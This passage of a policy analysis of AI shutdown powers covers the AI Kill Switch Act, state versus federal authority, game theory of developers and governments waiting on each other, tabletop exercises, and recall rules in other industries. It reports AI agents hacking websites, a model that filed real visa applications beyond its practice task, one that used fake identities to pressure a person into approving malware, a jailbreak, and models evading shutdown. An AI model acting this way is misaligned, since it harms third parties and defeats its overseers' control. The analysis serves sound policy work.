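For a catastrophe, this calculation favours the AI Kill Switch Act and California, which both let the order take effect before a court reviews it. It also shows a weakness in the Act, which sets a deadline for the company to go to court but not for the court to rule. A judge could hear the government's evidence in private within three days and suspend the order if the evidence looked weak. Officials could still act at night, and a bad order would do less damage.

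### Public or classified criteria

Under Trump's executive order of 2 June, the National Security Agency runs a classified benchmarking process to determine which models the government's voluntary review covers. The Atlantic Council article accepts that some technical details may need to stay secret, but calls for public criteria that set out, at a minimum, which capabilities trigger a review, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal or narrow an order.

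If the exact threshold for a shutdown order is public, a developer can train a model to score just below it, and a foreign intelligence service can learn which abilities worry American officials. Officials can reduce both risks by publishing the kind and severity of harm that justify an order while keeping the test questions secret. For example, an attacker would learn very little from a rule that a model must not let an unskilled person disable a power grid.

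The AI Kill Switch Act would set out the conditions for a shutdown order in a public statute. A company that receives an order must, as far as practicable, notify its users and explain how the order may affect them, which would make it hard for officials to order a shutdown in secret. The evidence behind an order would be much harder for the public to see, because the bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws and sets no deadline for the Secretary's report to Congress. After a model went offline, the public could wait months to learn why.

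### One agency or several

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would determine that an incident had occurred, issue the order, reconsider it, check that the company had complied and set the fine. Giving one official all these powers would make the process fast and make it clear who was responsible if the order turned out badly, but it would also leave the Secretary to review his or her own mistakes.

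The Atlantic Council article favors dividing the work between CAISI's evaluators and BIS's enforcers, with CISA supplying threat data. An obvious objection is that coordinating three agencies could take too long during an attack. CAISI is also underfunded and has no confirmed director, as the article acknowledges.

The separation is also weak because CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, so a secretary who wanted a model offline could pressure the evaluators as well as give the order. A written finding would still help, because evaluators who had to sign it would be harder to pressure, and a court could later compare it with the evidence. One compromise would let a single official stop a model immediately for, say, five days. The order would then lapse unless CAISI confirmed the danger in writing. This would keep the speed of the AI Kill Switch Act and add an outside check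 before the costs of a shutdown grew.

### State or federal power

Newsom argues for a state power on the grounds that the federal government has failed to act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how federal policy since 2025 has concentrated on removing obstacles to AI development while states have continued to pass their own laws. Many of the companies are in California, where a state order could reach their executives and engineers directly.

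But a state order may cut off users outside the state. If California ordered a company to stop serving Californians and the company could not tell where its users were, it might switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Officials elected in one state would then have decided for users everywhere. A company could argue that the Constitution limits a state's power to regulate business elsewhere. Two states might also issue conflicting orders, for example if one ordered a rollback to an earlier version that the other had banned.

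A single federal power would avoid these conflicts, but no one could act if the federal government chose not to. Lieu would accept a federal standard only if states could go beyond it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Emergency orders are not on that list, so California's shutdown power might survive, but the state would probably lose the new audits and faster reports that would help it decide when to use that power. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead keep state laws that protect the public more, but Broadband Breakfast found no revised bill text a week later. The Senate draft would override state AI laws.

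### Misuse, delay and false confidence

Opponents of a shutdown power fear that a government will use it against companies it dislikes. The Fable 5 order adds to that fear because it came during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Supporters can reply that officials had enough power to take the model offline without a shutdown law, and that a statute would at least require a recognised trigger. This is a good argument for a narrow statute, but a weaker one for the AI Kill Switch Act as written, because the bill defines loss of control so broadly. The bill would also leave the government's existing powers in place, so a president who could not meet its conditions could still use export controls unless Congress prevented it.

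Adam Thierer worries that officials could not act in time, and the AI Kill Switch Act adds to this concern by requiring an incident to occur before officials can order a shutdown. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point described another obstacle to ITPro, saying that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Her objection applies mainly to open-weight models and stolen copies.

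Thierer also warns that a kill-switch law would set a false baseline of safety. If politicians and customers treat a switch as proof that a model is under control, companies may spend less on preventing incidents. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security partly agrees. He told ITPro that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself, but would set a minimum standard for emergencies that developers must meet. The risk of false confidence is greatest when nobody has tried the switch, and the regular independent tests that California recommends would reduce that risk. But a test can only show that the switch works on a model running where its developer expects.

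### The free-speech objection

Shutting down a chatbot stops people from asking it questions and reading its answers, so the Cato Institute's free-speech objection to sanctions on AI companies also applies to a shutdown law. A government could take a model offline because its answers were critical of the president and claim it did so for safety.

Courts would probably uphold an order based on what a model did, such as hacking a hospital, rather than on opinions in its output. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, partly because the government's justification did not depend on what users said. The Court also asked whether the law restricted much more speech than necessary. California's rule that officials must use the least restrictive measure would help the state meet that test, but an order to shut down a whole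 model over one faulty tool might fail it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary, after an incident, order a company to suspend any account or "use pattern" that the Secretary considers at risk of violating the company's terms of service. This clause is harder to defend because those terms can prohibit legal speech, such as erotic fiction or political campaigning. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but officials could still use the clause to enforce private speech rules that they could not constitutionally write themselves. Congress could delete the clause without weakening the power to stop a dangerous model.

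## How each side can end up waiting for the other

A law can allow officials to stop a dangerous model without requiring them to do so. The developer may leave the decision to the officials, who may expect the developer to act because it controls the servers. This mutual waiting can delay a shutdown that both sides want.

### Why each side might hold back

Stopping a model costs its developer revenue straight away, and customers whose software breaks may demand compensation. The developer may therefore be better off if the government orders the stop. Many commercial contracts excuse a supplier that has to obey a government order, and a company that stops under protest doesn't have to admit that its product was dangerous. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline while insisting that the evidence was weak, which it could hardly have done if it had withdrawn the model voluntarily. Once a company has voluntarily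 withdrawn one model over a minor flaw, officials and customers may expect it to do the same next time.

Officials often depend on the developer to tell them how serious an incident is. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) warns that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures, which can hinder the response to a crisis. Officials may also doubt that they have the power to act. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a 2025 report in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the UK government lacked the powers needed to intervene.

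Fear of blame adds to the delay. Customers angry about a needless shutdown know whom to blame, but when a shutdown prevents a disaster, nobody can point to victims as evidence that it was needed. Officials may therefore want more proof before ordering one, as US regulators did before grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which one volunteer can provide something that benefits everyone, but each player would rather someone else took on the burden. If nobody volunteers, they all lose.

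Suppose a developer and a government each gain b if either one stops a model, and whoever acts loses a smaller amount, c. Each decides without knowing what the other will do.

| | Government acts | Government waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer acts** | Both get b − c | Developer gets b − c, government gets b |
| **Developer waits** | Developer gets b, government gets b − c | Both get 0 |

Each side's best choice depends on what the other does. The developer should wait if the government will act, and act if the government will wait. When each is unsure of the other, the game has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses partly at random and neither can do better by changing its own odds of acting.

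Let q be the probability that the government waits. The developer gets b − c if it acts. If it waits, it gets b only when the government acts, so its expected gain is (1 − q)b. It is willing to do either when

b − c = (1 − q)b

which gives

q = c/b

The government's position is the same, so each side waits with probability c/b, and neither acts with probability (c/b)². If the burden of acting (c) is 30 percent of the benefit (b), neither acts in 9 percent of incidents, rising to 64 percent of incidents if the burden is 80 percent of the benefit. Each side's expected gain is only b − c, the same as if it always acted.

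A more serious danger raises b, which makes inaction less likely. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) makes this point about such games in general. If b doubles while c stays the same, c/b falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the chance that nobody acts falls from 64 to 16 percent.

Adding decision-makers makes it more likely that nobody acts. In Diekmann's (1993) formula for N players, each waits with probability (c/b)^(1/(N − 1)). If a state agency could also order the stop, making three players, the chance that nobody acts would rise from 9 to 16 percent when c/b is 0.3, and from 64 to 72 percent when it is 0.8. Giving both state and federal officials the power to order a shutdown could therefore lead to more waiting, as well as conflicting orders.

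People sometimes fail to act when any of them could. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. But Perez also cites research by Richard Philpot and colleagues on security-camera footage of public conflicts, in which at least one bystander intervened nine times out of ten. Everyone may therefore wait less often than the mixed equilibrium predicts.

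The game also has two equilibria in which one side always acts and the other waits. A law can select the one in which the developer acts by requiring the developer to move first. If officials then wait, the developer gets b − c by acting and nothing by waiting, so it acts. Officials get the full b by waiting, so they have no reason to act. Diekmann notes that players usually cannot reach these equilibria without coordination, which a public rule would provide.

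Naming the side that should act first is enough only if acting is worthwhile for that side. In the earlier example, stopping a model cost the company $80 million, and the company expected to pay $200 million if the harm occurred. If the harm has a 20 percent chance of occurring, stopping the model avoids an expected loss of only $40 million, so the company keeps it running whatever the government does. The company is refusing to act rather than waiting for the government, so getting it to stop the model will take a penalty or an order.

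### How long the wait lasts

Incidents unfold over hours or days, so each side can watch the other and reconsider. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides and which ends when one gives in. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) applied the idea to people who wait for someone else to provide a public good. In its model, each person knows how much they would lose by acting but not how much the others would, and the person who would lose least eventually acts first.

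The calculation is simpler if both sides have the same cost, c, and know it. While the model runs, each side suffers damage d per hour. If the other side acts at a rate of λ per hour, then waiting a little longer saves λc per hour on average, because the other side may pay for the stop. A side is willing either to act or to wait when the saving equals the damage:

λc = d

Each side therefore acts at a rate of d/c. Together they act at a rate of 2d/c, so the expected delay is c/2d.

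If a stop costs the side that makes it $60 million (c), and each side loses $5 million (d) for every hour that both wait, the expected delay is six hours. Both figures are invented. There is a 14 percent chance that nobody has acted after 12 hours. On average, the two sides together lose $60 million while waiting, as much as the stop itself costs. Faster damage does not change that total, because doubling d halves the expected delay. People outside the company and the government may lose far more, but their losses affect the delay only if one of the two sides takes them into account.

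Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, found that when there is no known end date, there is an equilibrium for each player in which that player acts at once. A known end date almost always leaves only one outcome, and if the players are otherwise alike, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost acts immediately.

Suppose an attack will end by itself after 48 hours, each side loses $5 million an hour until it ends, and stopping it costs the developer $60 million or the government $100 million. After hour 28, the government would lose less by enduring the rest of the attack than by stopping it. The developer doesn't reach that point until hour 36. If the attack is still going at hour 28, the developer knows the government will never act, so it acts itself. Just before hour 28, the government can foresee this and waits, and the developer, foreseeing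 that, has no reason to delay. The same reasoning applies at every earlier hour, so the developer acts immediately. In a real incident, however, neither side is likely to know the other's costs or when the attack will end well enough to reason this way.

### What the models leave out

Both calculations assume that the two sides know the same facts, but the developer usually learns about an incident first. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, found that private information can produce a continuum of equilibria in which the two sides behave differently, so the theory alone does not determine who will give in. The sides also may not see each other's moves. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, treats games with and without this visibility separately, because players can time their decisions around each other's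 moves only if they can see them. If a developer throttled a model without officials noticing, the officials might order a shutdown that was no longer necessary.

The game-theoretic models also assume that both sides want the AI model stopped. A developer that sees no danger expects no benefit from stopping it, so the game does not describe its choice.

Companies and governments deal with each other repeatedly, so if officials step in early once, companies may wait for an order the next time. Officials may neglect their own ability to act if a company always stops its model first. Repeated dealings can also help, because officials have good reason to leave the first response to a company known for stopping quickly.

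### What tabletop exercises have found

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three recent exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members and talked through an invented crisis. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had public funding, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor's open-weight model offered the same capabilities with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT.

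The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not test FlowGPT independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a company that the state considered a strategic asset. The exercises are good evidence of why governments hesitate, but because only officials took part, they could not show whether a developer would have waited for the government.

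RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise has the same limitation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs with 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former US officials. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading worldwide.

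In every run, the players wanted to shut down infected robots, vehicles and other machines, but judged the government poorly equipped to do so without the companies that made or ran them. They also struggled to decide whether to blame China, terrorists or a rogue AI system, and these possibilities called for incompatible responses. Some measures made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. If officials agreed on these measures beforehand, they could start them before anyone had found the cause.

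A study by British researchers also recommends severity thresholds for escalation, along with formal data-sharing with AI companies. The study, described in Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026), combined a simulated security incident with interviews with 25 experts. It focused mainly on false information during a crisis rather than on a model that needed to be stopped.

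Some exercises do include companies. CISA has held two with industry, federal agencies and international participants to find ways to share information and work together on AI security incidents, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA (2025) then published a playbook of voluntary procedures for sharing information, but these do not settle who should stop a model.

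AI companies also rehearse on their own. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* relays an Axios report that executives have privately discussed scenarios such as a swarm of agents escaping an internal test. RAND's wider series of exercises includes industry leaders and, by Rich Girven's count, has run nine scenarios a total of 52 times. But no published exercise seems to have put a developer and a government on opposite sides and measured how long each waited for the other.

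### Waiting, ignorance and refusal in 2026

The company and the government are waiting for each other only if both know about the danger, both want the model stopped, and each holds back because it expects the other to act. None of the best-documented incidents of 2026 clearly meets all three conditions.

Most of the delays came from ignorance. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists attempts by AI agents to hack the Library and Archives Canada website on 28 May and 9 June. The research group Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first, and could not confidently link them to OpenAI.

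*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself later reported this to the government, and the department had processed none of them. Since the model was still filing applications in August, Anthropic had probably not noticed the first ones in May.

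| Case | Who knew what | Who acted | Cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Both sides knew of the jailbreak | The government, after Anthropic refused | Open refusal |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face | Ignorance |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI found out in August, Australia in September | OpenAI, by giving late notice | Ignorance, then OpenAI's silence |
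| Canadian archive website | Outside researchers reported it after four months | Transluce, by giving notice | Ignorance |
| US visa form | Anthropic probably missed the first applications | Anthropic, by giving notice | Probably ignorance |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI found the problem in its own tests | OpenAI | No known delay |

Mutual waiting was more likely in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to the Associated Press, the institute asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network, and the model created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malware. A government body ran the test and a company had built the model, so each could have expected the other to intervene. The Associated Press did not report any sign that either held back for that reason.

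Perez's survey of incidents did not record whether people were waiting for someone else, so it does not show that mutual waiting is common.

The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that mutual waiting is rare. A company that hopes for an order can say it is investigating, and officials can say they are monitoring. Outsiders would need internal messages from both sides to know what each was waiting for.

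### Acting too soon

A government or a company can also act too soon, on weak evidence. Bilodeau and Slivinski note that their model does not apply when someone would rather do an unpleasant job than let another person do it. A professor might run for department chair to keep a colleague out. A developer that expects a sweeping government order may withdraw a model early to keep control over how it returns. Officials who distrust a developer may issue an order before the company has time to offer a narrower fix. The Fable 5 order may have been an example, depending on how strong the government's unpublished evidence was.

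Players in RAND's exercises were often ready to move fast. Those in Robot Insurgency said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found a similar tendency in an exercise about developing artificial general intelligence. Players who thought the first country to develop it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Real officials may be more cautious, because the players risked nothing by being bold.

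A delay can be worthwhile if it produces better evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model does $5 million of damage an hour, and a mistaken stop costs $100 million. Stopping immediately wastes an expected $70 million, because there is a 70 percent chance that the stop is a mistake. Waiting for a test costs an expected $1.5 million an hour, so a test that gives a certain answer is worth waiting for if it takes less than about 47 hours. If a dangerous model does $100 million of damage an hour, the limit falls to 2 hours and 20 minutes. Throttling the model during the test would reduce the damage, so a longer test would be worthwhile.

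### Remedies for waiting

For a hosted model, the developer is the obvious one to act first, and California's advisers already expect it to. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force likewise said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. But Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

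If a model is stolen, the law should name one government agency to act first, because the developer cannot recall the copies and several agencies with the same power could wait for each other. Naming who acts first does not help when they don't know about the incident. That caused most of the known delays in 2026, so better monitoring would probably have helped more in those cases.

A deadline after which authority passes to the government can shorten the wait, but it can also encourage a developer to wait until the deadline. In the example with c = $60 million and d = $5 million, suppose officials are certain to act after four hours. The developer loses $20 million by waiting for them and $60 million by acting itself, so it waits. It would do the same for any deadline under 12 hours. Without a deadline, the expected delay is six hours, so a four-hour deadline shortens the delay and a ten-hour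 deadline lengthens it.

A penalty for letting the deadline pass would solve this problem. With a four-hour deadline, any penalty above $40 million makes it cheaper for the developer to act at once. Officials also have to act when the deadline arrives. If the law only allows them to order a stop, they may wait too, so it should require them either to issue an order or to record why they did not.

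Joint drills could reveal such problems before an emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that AI companies, providers of computing power and government agencies run regular simulations so that staff remember the emergency procedures. In a useful drill, on-call staff at a company and an agency would stop a model on test servers, and organisers would time each step. They could run the drill with and without a rule naming who acts first, to see whether the rule makes a difference. There is little evidence yet that drills shorten the response to an AI incident, but they cost little compared with even a short shutdown.

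Liability protection for precautionary stops would lower the cost of acting. If it reduced the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b) from 0.8 to 0.3 for both sides, the chance that nobody acts would fall from 64 to 9 percent. But a law would probably protect only the company. In the mixed equilibrium, each side's chance of waiting depends on the other side's costs, so protecting only the company would make the government more likely to act and leave the company's behaviour unchanged. In Bilodeau and Slivinski's version, lower costs make the company more likely to act. Since the models give different results, it would be safer to combine liability protection with a rule that the company moves first.

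The protection should also have limits. In the hospital example, if patients could not sue the developer, it would have even less reason to consider them before switching the model off. The law could block claims for lost business but still allow claims for injuries that a timely warning would have prevented. Even with this protection, the company would lose revenue, which may be its largest cost.

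Officials need a different kind of protection because they fear losing their jobs more than paying damages. They could record their evidence when they order a stop, so that a later inquiry could judge the decision by what they knew at the time.

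## How other industries divide the decision to stop

US bank regulators must close a failing bank by a fixed deadline or record why another step would be better. A similar rule for AI models could shorten the time a company and a government spend waiting for each other to act. Oil spills, aircraft and medical products have different rules for moving the decision from a company to a government, and a major failure has tested each of them.

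### Banks

Under a 1991 law on "prompt corrective action", regulators gain control over a bank in steps as its capital falls. Capital is roughly what the bank's owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with little of it may soon be unable to repay its depositors.

The ratios below come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The first three compare different kinds of capital with a bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. The leverage ratio compares core capital with assets without adjusting for risk.

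| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 (core) capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | Managers stay in control |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised (any one ratio) | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, and a recovery plan, generally within 45 days |
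| Significantly undercapitalised (any one ratio) | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulators must go further, for instance by forcing a share sale or dismissing directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | A receiver takes over, normally within 90 days |

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and $5 billion in capital, all of it core capital. A loss of $1.5 billion cuts its leverage ratio to about 3.6 percent, and its managers must write a recovery plan. If it loses another $1 billion, the ratio falls to about 2.6 percent and regulators can dismiss directors. A further loss of $600 million takes the ratio just below 2 percent, and the 90 days begin.

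Title 12 of the U.S. Code (*Banks and Banking*) makes it hard for a regulator to delay putting a critically undercapitalised bank into receivership. The regulator can choose an alternative only if it documents its reasons and the FDIC agrees, and that choice lapses after 90 days unless renewed. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised in the quarter beginning 270 days after it reached that level, it must go into receivership unless it meets strict conditions and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC certify that it is viable. If a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must review how the regulator supervised it.

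Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 without triggering any of these steps. Its parent company had a common equity ratio of 12 percent at the end of 2022, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. That was nearly twice what the top category requires. But SVB had put deposits into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and its capital ratios excluded losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity.

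On 8 March 2023, SVB's parent announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion on 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). California's bank regulator told the US Senate that the bank ended 9 March with a cash balance of about minus $958 million (Hewlett, 2023). California closed the bank on 10 March, using its general power over insolvent banks. The collapse took two days, while the first deadline under prompt corrective action is 45 days.

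Federal Reserve examiners had raised concerns about SVB's risk management since 2018. They began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. GAO partly blamed vague procedures, under which examiners were to consider the number of open concerns but had no threshold for when there were too many.

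The longer-term evidence on prompt corrective action is mixed. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that after 2007, every bank that went through the process and then failed cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had not gone through it. But this comparison leaves out banks that recovered because the rules forced them to raise capital. The number of banks and savings institutions below the "adequate" capital level fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, although GAO (2007) attributed part of the fall to a strong economy.

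GAO wants Congress to add triggers based on problems such as interest rate risk and poor management, which tend to appear before capital falls. FDIC officials objected that the warning signs of past crises may not fit the next one. Congress had not acted by February 2026, according to GAO.

AI has no agreed equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. The closest might be a failure rate in independent tests, such as how often a model gets around a shutdown command. A law could require a repair plan at one failure rate, limits on use at a higher rate and suspension at a still higher one. These triggers would suit a model whose safeguards slowly weaken, but they would miss a danger that nobody had thought to test for. Bank law deals with this problem by combining numerical triggers with a broad power to close a bank, and an AI law would need both too.

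Governments also examine large banks throughout the year, which none yet does with AI companies. Even so, the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency was ill-prepared to take over large regional banks in 2023, ABA Banking Journal reported. A government that wanted to take control of a model would need staff who could run it.

Banks are also easier to divide between countries than AI models. The Bank of England was able to sell SVB's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1 on 13 March 2023 because the subsidiary was a separate bank with its own capital. OpenAI has a separate Irish company, but that does not give European officials a separate copy of the model.

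### Oil spills

In the United States, the company that caused a small oil spill can usually clean it up itself, supervised by a federal on-scene coordinator, who at sea is normally a Coast Guard officer. If the cleanup is inadequate, the coordinator tells the company, and takes over if it still does not respond properly. The company may have to pay the government's costs.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Response to substantial threats to public health or welfare* (2011) sets out when control passes from the company to the coordinator. When a spill "poses or may present a substantial threat" to public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct all federal, state and private efforts to deal with it. The coordinator decides whether the threat is substantial, and does not have to show that the company has failed. This is the fourth rung of the ladder, because the company still does much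 of the work. Federal, state and company staff plan the response together in a unified command, but the coordinator "maintains authority".

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers. The government had a clear right to direct the response, and it appointed the head of the Coast Guard as its first National Incident Commander. But the well was about 1,500 metres down, and the oil industry had the ships and underwater robots that could reach it. BP held much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, or effective control over decisions, because officials depended on its equipment and knowledge.

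The staff of the presidential inquiry into the Macondo oil spill found that industry was "unprepared to respond to a deepwater blowout" and that the government was unprepared to supervise (McCoy, 2010, *Oil Spill Commission releases two new draft staff working papers*). The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, knew too little about deepwater wells. The government brought in more outside experts once this became apparent, according to Snow's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill*.

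Even then, some of those experts struggled to take part. Officials worked on the third floor of BP's Houston headquarters, while scientists from the national laboratories worked on the 18th. The scientists had no formal role in the command structure and missed meetings for about the first month, according to Deep Sea News' *Oil Spill Commission, working paper #6*.

The government also had poor information about the leak. Its early public estimate was 5,000 barrels a day, but scientists later put the flow at more than 50,000. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reports that inquiry staff thought the inaccurate figures might have hindered efforts to contain the oil at the wellhead. In late May, BP tried and failed to force the oil back by pumping heavy mud into the well.

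Over time, BP designed and built new containment equipment, and the government developed what the inquiry staff considered effective oversight. BP stopped the flow of oil on 15 July, 86 days after the blowout, by closing a new cap. By then the government knew enough to question BP's advice. Its scientists reviewed pressure readings, and officials let BP keep the cap closed for 24 hours at a time.

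An AI law could borrow the rule that officials may take charge of a serious incident before the company has failed. It could also make the company pay for the government's response and require a plan agreed in advance, as California's advisers propose. But officials had almost three months to learn about the Macondo well, while the attack on Hugging Face was over within three days. Officials would need to know the company's systems before a fast AI incident began. They might also have to find the source of the attack before acting, whereas at Macondo they already knew which company's well was leaking.

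### Aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer must report certain defects to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of confirming them. The manufacturer can advise airlines to stop flying an aircraft model but cannot force them to. The FAA can act when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, and in an emergency it can ground those aircraft without notice. Other countries can ban the aircraft from their own airspace without waiting for the FAA.

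A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Governments and Boeing responded to the second crash over three days:

| Date in 2019 | Decisions to ground the aircraft | Position of Boeing and the FAA |
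|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds its fleet | The FAA tells other regulators that the aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 March | The UK and the European Union ban flights | The FAA's acting head sees no basis for grounding |
| 13 March | Canada bans flights, then the FAA grounds the aircraft | Boeing recommends suspending the worldwide fleet |

The regulators had similar evidence at first but wanted different levels of proof. China acted because two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after takeoff. The FAA waited until 13 March, when it found evidence of a common cause in satellite tracking data and wreckage. This was probably not a volunteer's dilemma, because both Boeing and the FAA doubted that grounding was justified.

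The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the aircraft sooner. One had made a rough estimate that implied a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days, though managers had not reviewed it. If that was right and the risk was the same every day, a three-day wait carried about a 1.4 percent chance of an accident:

1 − 0.75^(3/60) ≈ 0.014

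After the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond to the fault involved and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee. The second crash came 132 days after the first, before the new software was ready.

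The FAA also knew less about the aircraft than its authority suggested. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and an international panel of regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how the software worked. The FAA had also approved the aircraft, so grounding it could suggest that the agency had made a mistake. An AI agency that tested a model before release could face the same embarrassment, which is a reason to have officials who did not test the model judge an incident.

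A flaw in a hosted AI model resembles a design flaw in an aircraft, because every user has the same product. As with aircraft, foreign regulators could decide for themselves whether to ban the model, and a few early bans might push the developer's own government to act. But a national ban would protect a country less well than grounding an aircraft does, because the model could still attack from abroad. AI incidents also lack reliable equivalents of aviation's crash-proof flight recorders and of investigators independent of the manufacturer.

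### Medical products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mostly on companies to recall their own products. It can order recalls of medical devices, but not of most medicines. For a device, it must first find a "reasonable probability" of serious harm or death. It then orders the company to stop distribution and warn doctors immediately. It offers the company a hearing within ten days, after which it can extend the order to a full recall. This sequence would suit many AI incidents, since the most urgent step comes first and the company gets a hearing before the most disruptive one.

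The FDA rarely needs to order a medical device recall. The Government Accountability Office counted 3,510 device recalls from 2005 to 2009, nearly all of them voluntary. In July 2019 the FDA asked Allergan to recall its textured breast implants after linking 481 of 573 known cases of a rare cancer to the company's products. Allergan announced a worldwide recall the same day. France had banned the implants in April, but in May the FDA had decided the evidence did not justify a ban.

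Allergan's quick response is weak evidence that companies cooperate because the FDA could order a recall anyway, since the company also faced lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Drug manufacturers usually comply with FDA requests even though the agency can seldom order them to recall a drug. In April 2020, it asked companies to withdraw the heartburn drug ranitidine, and they did. The FDA can still press drug companies in other ways, such as going to court to have products seized.

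Food recalls are a better test, because Congress gave the FDA power to order them only in 2011. In 2013 the FDA formally warned a pet-treat manufacturer and a seller of dietary supplements that it might use the power, and both recalled their products. The agency first ordered a recall in 2018, after a company refused to recall supplements contaminated with salmonella.

The FDA's power to order food recalls did not make them reliably fast. The health department's inspector general examined 30 food recalls from 2012 to 2015 and found that companies took an average of 57 days to start one after the FDA learned of the hazard. The sample was small and included no recalls before 2011, so it cannot show whether the power made companies faster. But it suggests that a power to order recalls works best when officials are visibly ready to use it. An AI agency could prepare an order while it waits for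 a company to answer its request.

The FDA's recall requests differ from the US government's demand that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 because the standard for ordering a device recall is public, so a company can judge whether the FDA would be likely to win if the company refused.

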